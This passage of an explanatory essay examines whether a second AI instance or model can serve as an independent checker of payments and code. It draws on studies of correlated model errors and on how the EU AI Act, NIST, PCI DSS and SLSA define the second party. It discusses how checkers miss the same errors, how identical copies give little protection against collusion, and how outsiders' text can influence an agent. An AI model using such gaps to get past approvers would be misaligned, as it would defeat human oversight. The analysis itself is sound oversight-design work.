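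Even so, a checker that sees "$9,400" and a request to approve it starts from the first agent's answer, just as a nurse does when a colleague has already announced the dose. The company can avoid this by giving the second instance only the invoice and asking for the amount due. A fixed program then compares that amount with the one on the voucher. The second instance never judges the first one's work, so it can't favor it, and if only one of them makes an ordinary slip, the amounts won't match.

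This can't remove the effect of both instances having the same weights. If the invoice lists a deposit that the customer has already paid, and the model tends to overlook deposits, both may arrive at $9,400. The program will then find that the amounts match, and the company will overpay the supplier.

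## Whether separate instances and different models make separate mistakes

How often the company overpays in this way depends on how often both instances overlook the same deposit. Suppose each instance misses 10% of bad vouchers. We can multiply the two rates and conclude that only 1% get past both only if the misses are *independent*, meaning that a miss by one instance makes a miss by the other no more likely.

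### How often both checkers miss

Let each of two checkers miss a bad voucher with probability $p$, and let $r$ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers always miss the same vouchers. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

Here $p^2$ is the chance that two independent checkers both miss, and $r\,p(1-p)$ is the extra overlap, or covariance. It has this form because correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are both $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With $p = 0.1$:

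| Correlation | Both miss | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the company tests the second checker by itself, it will find a catch rate of 90% in all three cases. The last column matters more, because the second check is meant to catch what the first one missed.

People's mistakes aren't independent either. If each nurse in a pair missed as many errors as a nurse working alone, the trial with simulated drug doses implies a correlation of about 0.47 between the two nurses' misses.

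Two instances can have correlated misses without exchanging a message. Suppose 80 of every 100 bad vouchers contain obvious mistakes, which neither instance ever misses. The other 20 involve deposits, and each instance misses half of these, independently of the other. Each instance then misses 10 vouchers in 100, and both miss 5, which is a correlation of 0.44. If their misses were independent across all 100 vouchers, both would miss only 1. The overlap is larger because all their misses fall among the same 20 vouchers.

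More checks would help with the deposits, since ten instances would all miss a given deposit only once in 1,024 times. But if the model always misreads a certain invoice layout, no number of checks will catch those vouchers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes repeated checking in this way and recommends measuring a checker on errors that the preparing model makes. A checker can be very good at catching random errors and still miss many of the preparing model's errors.

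*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when fifteen small models estimated unknown quantities. After the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question, the remaining errors in two of its answers were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03). Averaging repeated answers from the same model therefore reduces the noise but not the model's average error. The average errors of different models correlated at about 0.65, by measures that limit the influence of extreme values.

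### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers met this problem long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that the majority of versions produce. The method is most effective if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do. Without communicating with each other, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

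Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. They combined 23 models, running in five agent systems, with three programming languages. This gave 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. That estimate treats every input as equally hard, so the excess could arise without any contact between the agents if some inputs are difficult for many of them.

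Most of the overlap came from one geometrical mistake. Two of the program's fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, but a circle about as wide as the distance between the two outermost points would contain them. Agents from different developers made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

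Majority voting helped anyway:

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 48 | 17,296 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Failures of the worst | 10,469 | 419 |

Much of the drop from 387 to 131 comes from one bad program. It failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures by single programs, while the other 47 averaged about 173. A vote easily removes a mistake that only one program makes. But if two of the three programs share the circle mistake, they outvote the correct one, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

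### How much of the possible gain remains

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit of voting survives correlated failures. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages and then calculated

$$\frac{\text{reliability with voting} - \text{average reliability of one program}}{\text{reliability if failures were independent} - \text{average reliability of one program}}.$$

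A value of 1 means that voting achieves everything independence would offer, and 0 means it achieves nothing.

| Group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All programs from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Programs from at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models clearly helped, though voting still delivered less than half of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than asking a model for unconventional solutions, which made almost no difference. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least correlated failures, achieved 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best model alone.

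Programs can also look more diverse than they are. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the grid's contents were arranged.

An approver who notices a mistake can stop the payment, but in a majority vote, two mistaken voters can overrule a correct one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model (90.5%). Yet at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%. If the company paid only when all fifteen agreed, they could be unanimously wrong at most 1.6% of the time, but a person would have to settle a great many disagreements.

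For the same reason, requiring a second approver can't let more bad vouchers through, as long as the first stays as careful as before. The weak results for voting therefore understate what a second approver could do. But they do show how often models are wrong on the same cases, which also limits how much a second approver can help.

### Models from different developers

A second checker from another developer may still make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different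 companies.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because a well-written question contains a tempting wrong answer that can lead models to the same mistake. A faulty answer key would also make good models appear to share an error. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in programming, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. It is therefore unclear whether better models will generally make more similar mistakes.

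If a fixed program compares the amounts from two instances, an error gets through only when both give the same wrong amount, because the program flags any difference. Suppose each instance gets the amount wrong on 10% of vouchers, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of vouchers. If they give the same wrong amount in 60% of those cases, 3.3% of all vouchers get through with an error. Random slips would rarely lead both instances to the same wrong amount, but overlooking the same deposit would lead them both to it.

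Using models from different families can make their errors less correlated without much reducing how often they accept the same false claim. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested fifteen models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another kind of classifier, the share was lower for pairs from the same family, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%.

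If the checkers have different miss rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose both miss rates are 20%. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both miss rates to 15% reduces joint misses to 6.8%. A company that replaces an accurate checker with a less accurate one from another developer could easily end up with more joint misses.

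#### Larger panels

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar r$ between their errors, they are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2, and no number of additional judges with that correlation would bring the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Rewording the question made no difference, and telling the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

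By the same measure, simulated panels of ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent judges. This comparison probably favors the humans, because the panels were simulated from the answers of the same annotators whose majority choice counted as correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three developers' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters.

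Low error correlation between pairs of models doesn't guarantee that a large panel is safe. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same set of mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems. The rate predicted from the pairwise correlations was only about 2.3%. The 5.2% was just 17 problems, so the exact rate is uncertain. But mathematically, panels with the same error rates and pairwise correlations can still differ in how often every model fails.

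Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They had models check agents' research reports and coding work against specific requirements, which is close to an approver's job. Majority voting made the verdicts more reliable, though with diminishing returns, so the voters can't all have been making the same mistakes.

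Companies can also measure how diverse models are instead of inferring it from brand names. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for their measured diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The reductions were modest, from 0.2 to 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions. One difference companies can measure is how readily models object. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that verify citations, found that similarly strict checkers made correlated errors, so adding another equally strict checker brought little new evidence.

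### A direct test of reviewers

Experiments on writing code are only indirect evidence about approvers, because a model reviewing finished code might catch a mistake it would have made itself, or miss one it would never make. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song Tae-Eun tested reviewers directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote thirty artifacts (ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.6, looked for the 150 errors over 900 review sessions.

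| Two reviews of each artifact | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two by fresh instances of Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by a fresh instance of Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 (56.7%) |

In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, for a total of 85. If their findings had been independent, they would have shared about 24 and found about 96 in total. The correlation between their misses was about 0.31. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

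The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer. Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 artifacts for which all sessions worked. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval was −2.1 to 10.3, which is compatible with no benefit from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better alone than a fresh instance of Claude.

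The type of work mattered too. GPT-5.4 scored much higher than Claude on the tutorials, but slightly lower on code, where it raised more objections that matched no planted error. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance.

The data also have problems. Song worked alone. The records of Claude's reviews don't include its original output, so nobody can check the records against that output. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. The three runs with fresh instances of Claude varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. A program scored the reviews by comparing locations and keywords with a Korean answer key, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. The program may therefore have missed some of Claude's correct findings, which would exaggerate the advantage of the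 mixed pair.

The errors were also planted. A model that deliberately changes a number starts with the correct one, so such errors reveal little about the mistakes it makes unintentionally. Those mistakes are the most likely to get past another instance of the same model, so the experiment could have understated the value of using a different model. In Song's reanalysis of public data on models' natural errors, the mixed pair found only 0.5 points more than two same-model reviews, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2, though the data came from models of early 2024.

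For now, a strong model from another developer is a sensible second reviewer, though the evidence for choosing a strong model is better than the evidence that the developer matters.

### Other ways to separate the mistakes

A second instance that works out the answer from scratch may still repeat the first one's mistake. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six small models that answer questions about medical images. When a model had given a wrong answer, a new attempt that couldn't see that answer produced the same or a compatible one 79% of the time.

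Asking a narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival. A fresh instance then reported that detail without seeing either answer, and the verdict depended on its report. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had previously accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. The voucher company could ask its second instance, "Does the invoice list anything already paid?" An instance that overlooks deposits when working out a total may well notice one when asked about it.

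**Different information** can keep two instances with the same weights from making the same mistake. If one instance reads the invoice and the other reads the bank's record of earlier payments to the supplier, the second can find the deposit even if the model misreads invoices. This doesn't help if somebody compiled the payment record from the same misread invoices.

**Running tests** checks what a program does, not whether a model finds its code convincing. Nogueira and colleagues discarded 40.8% of the generated programs for failing at least one of three basic tests. But tests miss rare faults. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of failing any of 200 random tests, which explains how the circle mistake got past Ron and colleagues' screening.

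**Fixed programs** don't have a language model's habits, so they have little reason to make the same mistakes. A program that subtracts recorded payments from the invoice total will do so every time, but its result will be wrong if the recorded figures are wrong. *Grading the Graders* (2026) makes this point about software that checks mathematical proofs, which can verify every step even though a model may have written the wrong statement to prove. Similarly, if the preparing agent types $9,400 into both the voucher and the field for the amount due, a program that compares the two will approve the payment even if that amount is wrong. The company has to give the program figures that the agent didn't enter, such as the supplier's electronic invoice and the bank's own records.

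## Whom laws, standards and auditors accept as the second party

A company may fail an audit because a rule requires the second party to be a person, even if it has good evidence that its software checker catches what the first checker misses. Such rules use several terms for the second party, including "natural person", "individual", "role" and "trusted person". Some of these terms exclude software outright, while others leave room for argument, usually because the people who wrote the rules weren't thinking of AI agents.

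### Two natural persons in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the strictest wording, which applies to remote biometric identification. These systems identify people at a distance by comparing, say, their faces with a database. Under the current Article 14(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organization using such a system may not act on a match until "at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a legal person such as a company.

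If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, two people must each check the match before anyone turns the visitor away. The system that produced the match doesn't count as one of the two, and neither would a second model from another developer, however accurate.

In the Act's preamble, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 73*, the legislators justified the rule by the serious consequences that an incorrect match can have for the person concerned. The rule is therefore meant to catch errors, which is the purpose software can serve most easily. A program that compares faces by a different method might well catch an error that two tired guards would miss. The stadium may use one as an additional check, but it still needs both guards.

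The Act is much less strict about the relationship between the two people. According to the recital, they may work for the same organization, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It can be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. The log shows that Bob confirmed the match, but not that he looked at the face. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is sensible, but people who know about the bias may still have it, and both guards start from the match the system proposed.

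Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum can be exempt, but only where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are obvious users of this technology, so the exception could cover a large share of cases.

Nobody has to follow the rule yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, but it kept the wording about two natural persons. The rules for the group of high-risk systems that includes remote biometric identification will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026.

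### Individuals and roles in the NIST catalogue

US federal agencies choose their security controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, which many companies also use. AC-5, the control on separation of duties, requires an organization to document which "duties of individuals" need to be separated, and to set access permissions accordingly. NIST's discussion of the control describes dividing functions among "different individuals or roles". AC-3(2), on dual authorization, covers whichever commands the organization selects, and NIST explains that it requires the approval of "two authorized individuals".

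The word "roles" makes AC-5 the looser of the two. If different roles are enough, a company could give one agent the preparer role and another the approver role and claim to have separated the duties. But the control refers to individuals, and roles separate people only if nobody holds both. AC-5 also lets the company decide which duties need separating.

AC-3(2) is harder to read as allowing software to be the second party. NIST uses the word "individuals" for dual authorization, whereas elsewhere in the catalogue it writes "users or processes acting on behalf of users" when it means to include software.

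A company might also use that phrase to argue that if an agent is a process acting on Bob's behalf, its approval is Bob's, so two individuals have taken part when Ann prepares a payment and Bob's agent approves it. This treats a decision that Bob delegated as one he made. An auditor who only compares names might accept the argument, but Bob would have approved a payment he had never seen. By the same argument, two agents acting for Ann can supply only one approval between them.

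NIST gives insider threats as the reason for dual authorization and suggests rotating the duty among people to make collusion harder. Rotating the duty among identical copies of a model, or picking one of them at random as the approver, would add little protection against collusion.

The catalogue does define independence for software in one place. When information passes between security domains, such as a classified network and an open one, AC-4(27) calls for redundant and independent filters. Independent filters must use different code bases and supporting libraries, and must run as separate processes. NIST's example is two JPEG filters that use libraries from different vendors.

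Two instances of one model would run as separate processes but fail the rest of this test. Weights aren't code in the ordinary sense, but they determine what a model accepts or rejects, much as code does in a filter. Models from two developers would come closer to passing, although the experiments on correlated errors show that they can still accept the same false claims. AC-4(27) applies to filters, so passing its test wouldn't make a program one of the individuals in AC-3(2). The test does suggest that running as a separate process is, on its own, a poor reason to call software independent.

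Neither AC-5 nor AC-3(2) mentions AI. NIST is preparing overlays that adapt the catalogue's controls to particular kinds of system. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a January outline, puts the volume on single agents and groups of agents last in the planned order of release, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027. Agents were still only a proposed use case in October, when NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* under an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

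### Code review in the payment card standard

Companies that handle payment cards follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Under requirement 6.2.3.1 in WithPCI's online copy of the standard, "individuals other than the originating code author" must review each change before release. These reviewers must know about code review and secure coding. Management must then review and approve the change.

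According to *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, The Art of Service's paraphrase of the standard, somebody with formal responsibility for releases counts as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the change. A change therefore involves at least three people: its author, a reviewer and a manager.

If an agent writes the change at Ann's request and counts as the "originating code author", Ann is an individual other than the author, so she may review the code she requested. With a manager's approval, only Ann and the manager are needed. The wording of 6.2.3.1 does not rule this out, though GitHub prevents it by not counting the requester's approval.

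The requirement also applies only to manual reviews, and WithPCI reproduces the standard's explanation that reviews may be manual, automated or both. An agent's review seems closer to an automated one. If so, a company that relied on automated reviews alone would need neither the separate reviewer nor the manager under 6.2.3.1, though other parts of the standard may still require somebody's approval. The wording doesn't prohibit the same model from writing and reviewing the code either. That issue may never have arisen before models could do both jobs, because a scanner that looks for known faults doesn't write code that it could then review too leniently.

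Some in the industry have gone further and accepted a tool as the reviewer other than the author. *Code Reviews*, a 2022 article by the company SecurityMetrics on an earlier version of the rule, listed "automated tooling" alongside internal staff and third parties. Stanford University's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy* keeps the standard's word, "individuals".

### Trusted persons and trusted robots in SLSA

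SLSA is a standard for protecting software from tampering while people write and build it. At the highest of the four levels in its *Source* track, two or more "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch, a line of code that a team guards against unapproved edits. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes, so an AI agent cannot count as one. The two may be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers.

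An agent with its own identity isn't a trusted person, so two humans have to review any change it uploads. A GitHub team that requires only one approval would therefore not meet the requirement when Copilot uploads a change and Bob approves it, even if Bob played no part in requesting it. If the agent works through Ann's login instead, the record shows Ann as the uploader, and Bob appears to be the second person required.

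SLSA has a separate category for automated accounts, the "trusted robot". An organization may give such a robot a permanent exception that lets it, for example, merge a change without two-party review. Examples include bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates the outside software that a project uses. The exception doesn't make the robot one of the two parties, so a company can't meet the ordinary rule by combining a robot's approval with one person's.

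A general coding agent would also have trouble qualifying as a trusted robot. A trusted robot may act only in "explicitly defined contexts", and no one may have unilateral influence over its identity or code. The second condition resembles Sandhu's rule that no single programmer should be able to modify all the programs in a payment. It is probably too weak for an AI agent, because a stranger can influence the agent through text it reads, without touching its code. An organization that wants to exempt an agent from review should extend the condition to the agent's instructions and weights, and keep the agent away from text that outsiders can write.

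SLSA also requires the organization to enforce a rule continuously. If a change goes in while a rule is off, the organization has to restart its compliance record from a later change. Manji's team, whose script briefly set the number of required approvals to zero, would have had to restart its record.

### What assessors want to know about agents

PCI SSC maintains PCI DSS, the payment card standard that assessors check companies against. Its *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments Guidelines* (2025) allows assessors to use AI for tasks such as reviewing documents and drafting reports. The council warns of false positives and incorrect assumptions, and states that the assessor "always remains responsible for all work performed".

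PCI SSC takes a similar view of the companies being assessed. Its September 2025 *AI Principles Securing the Use of AI in Payment Environments* called for companies to log and monitor what an AI system does and to be able to hold "a (human) individual" responsible for it. This helps with attribution but doesn't ensure separation of duty, because the same individual could be responsible for both the agent that prepares an action and the agent that approves it.

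### The texts compared

| Rule | Required parties | Purpose | Can software be one of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two natural persons | Preventing wrong identifications | No |
| SP 800-53, AC-5 | Different individuals or roles | Preventing abuse of privileges | Unclear |
| SP 800-53, AC-3(2) | Two authorized individuals | Reducing insider threats | Probably not |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 | Individuals other than the author, and management | Finding security vulnerabilities | Not in a manual review; automated reviews are outside the rule |
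| SLSA Source, Level 4 | Two or more trusted persons, defined as humans | Preventing unilateral changes | No, but some robots may be exempt |

The strictness of the rules' wording doesn't correspond to their purpose. The AI Act requires human checks to catch errors, whereas AC-5, which is about people abusing their authority, has the loosest wording of the five.

### "Person" as a word and as a purpose

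Where a text doesn't define its term for the second party, as with NIST's "individuals", an organization can read the term in two ways. It can take it to mean human beings, which excludes all agents, or it can consider what the second party is for and count an agent that serves that purpose.

The literal reading fits ordinary usage and the rest of the catalogue, where NIST names processes when it means them. It is also easy to audit. An assessor can check within minutes whether two employees approved a payment, but would need a large test to measure how often two models miss the same errors. And the reading doesn't depend on the judgment of a company that would save a salary by deciding that an AI agent counts as the second party.

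The weakness of this requirement is that a person can meet it without providing a useful check. Dana counts as an authorized individual even if she approves thirty vouchers within seconds, while a program that compares every voucher with the supplier's electronic invoice does not.

Supporters of the purposive reading can point out that NIST says its controls are, with few exceptions, technology-neutral so that organizations focus on the protection they need. PCI DSS has a formal version of this reading, the customized approach, which lets a company meet a requirement's stated objective by other means. For 6.2.3.1, the objective is that the manual review process "cannot be bypassed and is effective at discovering security vulnerabilities". A company could cite that objective to argue for using an agent as the reviewer, but it would have to explain how an agent's review is manual.

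The agent also has to serve the purpose of the control. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state guideline, lists two purposes, reducing fraud and reducing errors, and an agent that is good at finding mistakes has met only the second. AC-3(2) is concerned with insiders, so the company would have to show that no insider can instruct the approving agent or keep asking new instances until one agrees.

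Companies usually appeal to a rule's purpose to justify accepting software as the second party, but the same argument can disqualify a person. Suppose Ann tells an agent to write code and then reviews it herself. She meets the wording of a rule that the reviewer be an individual other than the author, yet she could have asked the agent for the flaw she is supposed to find. A company that accepts an agent because of the rule's purpose can hardly ignore that purpose when it excludes Ann.

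The literal reading seems better for deciding whether a company has met the minimum, because wrongly counting an agent can leave a payment with only one human involved, while wrongly excluding one creates some extra work. The humans who remain must then also satisfy the rule's purpose. None of these rules prevents a company from adding an agent as a third check, which avoids the dispute.
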